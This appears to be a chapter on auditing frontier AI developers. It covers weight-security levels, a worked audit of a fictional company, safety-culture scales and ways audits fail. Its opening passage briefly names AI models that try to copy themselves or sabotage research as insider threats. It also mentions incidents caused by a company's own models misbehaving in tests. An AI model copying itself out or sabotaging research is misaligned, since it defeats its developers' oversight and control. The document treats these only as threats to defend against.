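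The draft proposes keeping weights on a network with no outside connections and physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At 10 megabits per second, copying out 5 terabytes of weights would take about 46 days. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. They count AI models that try to copy themselves or sabotage research as insider threats, but the draft doesn't yet include defenses specific to them.

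An auditor can already use the draft to test a developer's intentions. Secure buildings and specialized chips take years to plan, so a developer that promises SL5 by 2029 should have budgets, sites and supplier contracts now. If it has none of these, it isn't treating the promise as a priority.

The original levels cover only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels for the research methods that make models better. These methods are harder to protect than weights, because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

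Safety has no equivalent of RAND's security levels. RAND could put attackers on one scale because it assumed that each category could do everything the weaker ones could. The harms an AI system might cause can't be ranked that way. A model that always refuses to help with weapons may still break into websites, and a model that stays within its instructions may help a criminal who gives it harmful ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, announced a shared minimum standard for safeguards, but the standard covers only misuse. For now, an auditor can judge security against RAND's levels and safety against the company's own framework, and should report the two conclusions separately.

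### A worked audit

Fennick is a fictional developer with 2,000 employees, twice as many as a year ago. It says its weights are safe from criminals and insiders, which amounts to claiming SL3. An auditor spends five months there, chooses its own samples and interviews 45 people. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down what would count as a concern.

| Measure | Concern if | Result |
|---|---|---|
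| Security spending per account that can reach the weights | It falls by more than 25% in a year | Down 20%, from $150,000 ($60 million for 400 accounts) to $120,000 ($120 million for 1,000) |
| Security funding refused | The rate is over 1.5 times that of product teams | 20% ($30 million of $150 million), compared with 18% for product teams |
| Findings past their original deadline | Over 25% on any major group of systems | 60% (54 of 90) on systems that hold weights, 17% (36 of 210) elsewhere |
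| Release decisions | Managers overrode a security objection without a written reason | None found. Fennick delayed one release by 19 days to fix a leak of customer data, which cost it about $40 million |
| Time from the first sign of an incident to someone with authority | The median is over one day for any type of incident | Five hours for nine ordinary incidents, nine days for three that Fennick's own models caused |

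Fennick does well on money, and the delayed release is impressive. But the overdue findings suggest different priorities, so the auditor looks at when managers postponed the repairs. Over the year, managers extended 80 deadlines on the systems that hold weights. Fennick had two large training runs that year, and 44 of the extensions came in the three weeks before one or the other. Those six weeks are about 12 percent of the year, so about nine extensions would have fallen in them if the 80 had been spread evenly.

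Fennick's engineers avoid changing important systems just before a training run, because a mistake could ruin it. That reasonably explains why they postponed the repairs, but not why 31 of the 44 were still unfinished three months after each run ended.

The slow incidents deserve less weight. Seven of the nine researchers involved hadn't known that a model's misbehavior in a test counted as a security incident, and Fennick's written procedure didn't cover such misbehavior. This looks like a gap in training. It would become evidence about culture if Fennick left the procedure unchanged after the auditor pointed out the omission.

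Customers would have noticed a leak of their data, but a stolen model might have gone unnoticed for years. Fennick seems willing to delay a release for security that its customers can see, but not to disrupt its training schedule for security they can't. This would explain both the delayed release and the late repairs. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar mismatch, in which a company protects its public product well and leaves its weights exposed.

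The auditor grades each area as "no pattern found," "isolated lapses" or "a repeated pattern," and reaches these conclusions:

- **Systems that hold weights:** a repeated pattern of putting the training schedule ahead of known security repairs. The auditor has moderate confidence in this, because the timing is clear but no document shows a manager making the choice.
- **Customer-facing systems:** no pattern found, also with moderate confidence.
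- **Fennick's security claim:** not supported. SL3 calls for people to work with weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and 300 of the 1,000 accounts can copy them directly.
- **Assurance level:** AAL-2. The auditor saw records from across the company but assumed that its samples were representative and that Fennick wasn't deliberately deceiving it.

Fennick also refused to hand over the papers for one board meeting and gave no reason. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference from this, as auditors do in other fields. The auditor therefore gives the board no credit for discussing the late repairs.

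After reading the draft report, Fennick produces a memo written before the first training run. In it, the head of infrastructure explains that most repairs depend on a new access system due in the fall, extends the deadlines until then, and orders an alert on every large data transfer. The auditor checks the file's history and confirms that the alert has worked throughout.

Suppose the auditor had thought it four times as likely that Fennick put its schedule first as that it had a good reason to wait. If a memo like this, with a working alert, is ten times as likely when a company has a good reason as when it puts its schedule first, the odds change from 4:1 to 4:10. The chance that the schedule came first falls from 80 percent to about 29 percent, and the grade changes to isolated lapses. These numbers are only judgments, but writing them down makes it harder to give a favorable document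 too much weight. The conclusion about SL3 stays the same. If the alert had never worked, the memo would have counted against Fennick, because it would show that managers knew of the risk and relied on a safeguard nobody had checked.

### From pathological to generative

Some assessors prefer to place an organization on a scale of safety cultures. Ron Westrum, a sociologist, described three types. People in a pathological organization hide information and punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic one they tolerate the messenger but may ignore the message, and in a generative one they actively look for information and train people to bring it. Hudson, in *Safety Culture*, a paper presented in 1999, describes a version with five stages:

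1. **Pathological:** people care less about safety than about not getting caught.
2. **Reactive:** managers pay attention after accidents and blame individuals for them.
3. **Calculative:** the company follows procedures and collects plenty of statistics, but safety is still an add-on.
4. **Proactive:** managers go out and look for problems themselves.
5. **Generative:** safety is part of all the company's work, and people stay uneasy even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time.

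The scale is a good source of interview questions, such as what happened to the last person who brought bad news. It is less useful for grading, because a company can be at different stages in different places, as BP's refineries were. Fennick might be proactive about customer data and reactive about model weights. The stages also have no fixed distance between them, so averaging a 2 and a 4 into a 3 would be meaningless.

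In Hudson's description, a generative company needs no special safety meetings because people discuss safety in all their other meetings, while a calculative company produces many graphs and procedures. An auditor who counted documents would probably rate the calculative company higher, although Hudson ranks it lower. An auditor who relied on interviews could overrate a young AI developer where people talk openly about problems but nobody keeps an access list. Hudson thinks companies can't skip the calculative stage, so that developer isn't generative yet.

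Hudson reports that a detailed version of the scale reliably distinguished between organizations in the oil and gas industry, for which it was designed. That industry has enough accidents and near misses to show how a company reacts to them, but an AI developer that has never detected a theft has no comparable record to judge.

### A score or a reasoned opinion

Boards and customers often want a single number. Suppose the auditor scores Fennick out of 10 on the five measures in the table, before the memo turns up, and gives it 7 for spending, 9 for refusals, 2 for overdue findings, 9 for release decisions and 5 for incident times. The average is 6.4, which sounds acceptable. Counting the overdue findings twice lowers it to 5.7. A reader can't learn from either number that the trouble is in the systems that hold the model weights.

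An average also lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. RAND found that security doesn't work that way, because a thief needs only one way in. Excellent software defenses won't stop a visitor who can walk out with a disk.

Scores are still useful for comparing many companies or following one over several years, and the Future of Life Institute could hardly rank nine developers without them. They are also harder to weaken than a written opinion, in which a company's lawyers can get "repeatedly" changed to "on occasion." Fennick's auditor guarded against this by using fixed grades and writing down its criteria in advance. It could also publish the five results without adding them up.

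Brundage and colleagues say an audit report should state its scope, what it left out and why, its assurance level, its conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that reviewers also point out any company commitment that was too vague to check.

### How audits fail

*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines what investigators wrote about audits in 44 reports on major accidents. It identifies nine kinds of failure, including misjudging which threats mattered, letting known problems get worse, and focusing on paperwork instead of operations. Because all 44 reports followed accidents, the study can't show how often audits fail, but it is a good guide to what to look for. The table combines some of these failures with others that are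 likely at an AI developer.

| Failure | How it happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The auditor confirms that documents exist | The report cites policies but no tests |
| Untestable criteria | The company's promises are so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy them | The auditor can't describe what failing would have looked like |
| Staged interviews | Managers choose or coach the people the auditor meets | Several people use the same phrases, and none can name a decision they disagreed with |
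| Showpiece | The company offers its best-run system for inspection | The report has no list of the company's other models and internal tools |
| Stale findings | A new model, system or manager arrives after the audit | The report doesn't say what would make its conclusions expire |
| Softened findings | The auditor hopes for more work from the company | The wording gets milder between drafts without new evidence |
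| Silent failure | The auditor misses a threat while praising the company | The report praises areas where the auditor tested nothing |

Interviews can mislead even if no one has coached the staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that employees may fear retaliation, and that they may also stay quiet together if they all stand to gain from a release. Private interviews help with the fear but probably not with the shared interest in the company's share price, so the auditor also has to compare what people say with what they wrote at the time.

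Gomez and colleagues expect findings from tests of a model's behavior to go out of date fastest, those about controls such as access and logging more slowly, and those about governance slowest. For example, a year-old conclusion about who can stop a release may still be sound even if a test of the model's safeguards from the same month is no longer useful.

Silent failure is the hardest to notice because the report looks like good news. A board can check for it by asking the auditor to examine some systems before seeing internal audit's findings on them. If internal audit knew of ten serious weaknesses in those systems and the auditor finds only two of them, the auditor has probably also missed most of the weaknesses that internal audit doesn't know about.
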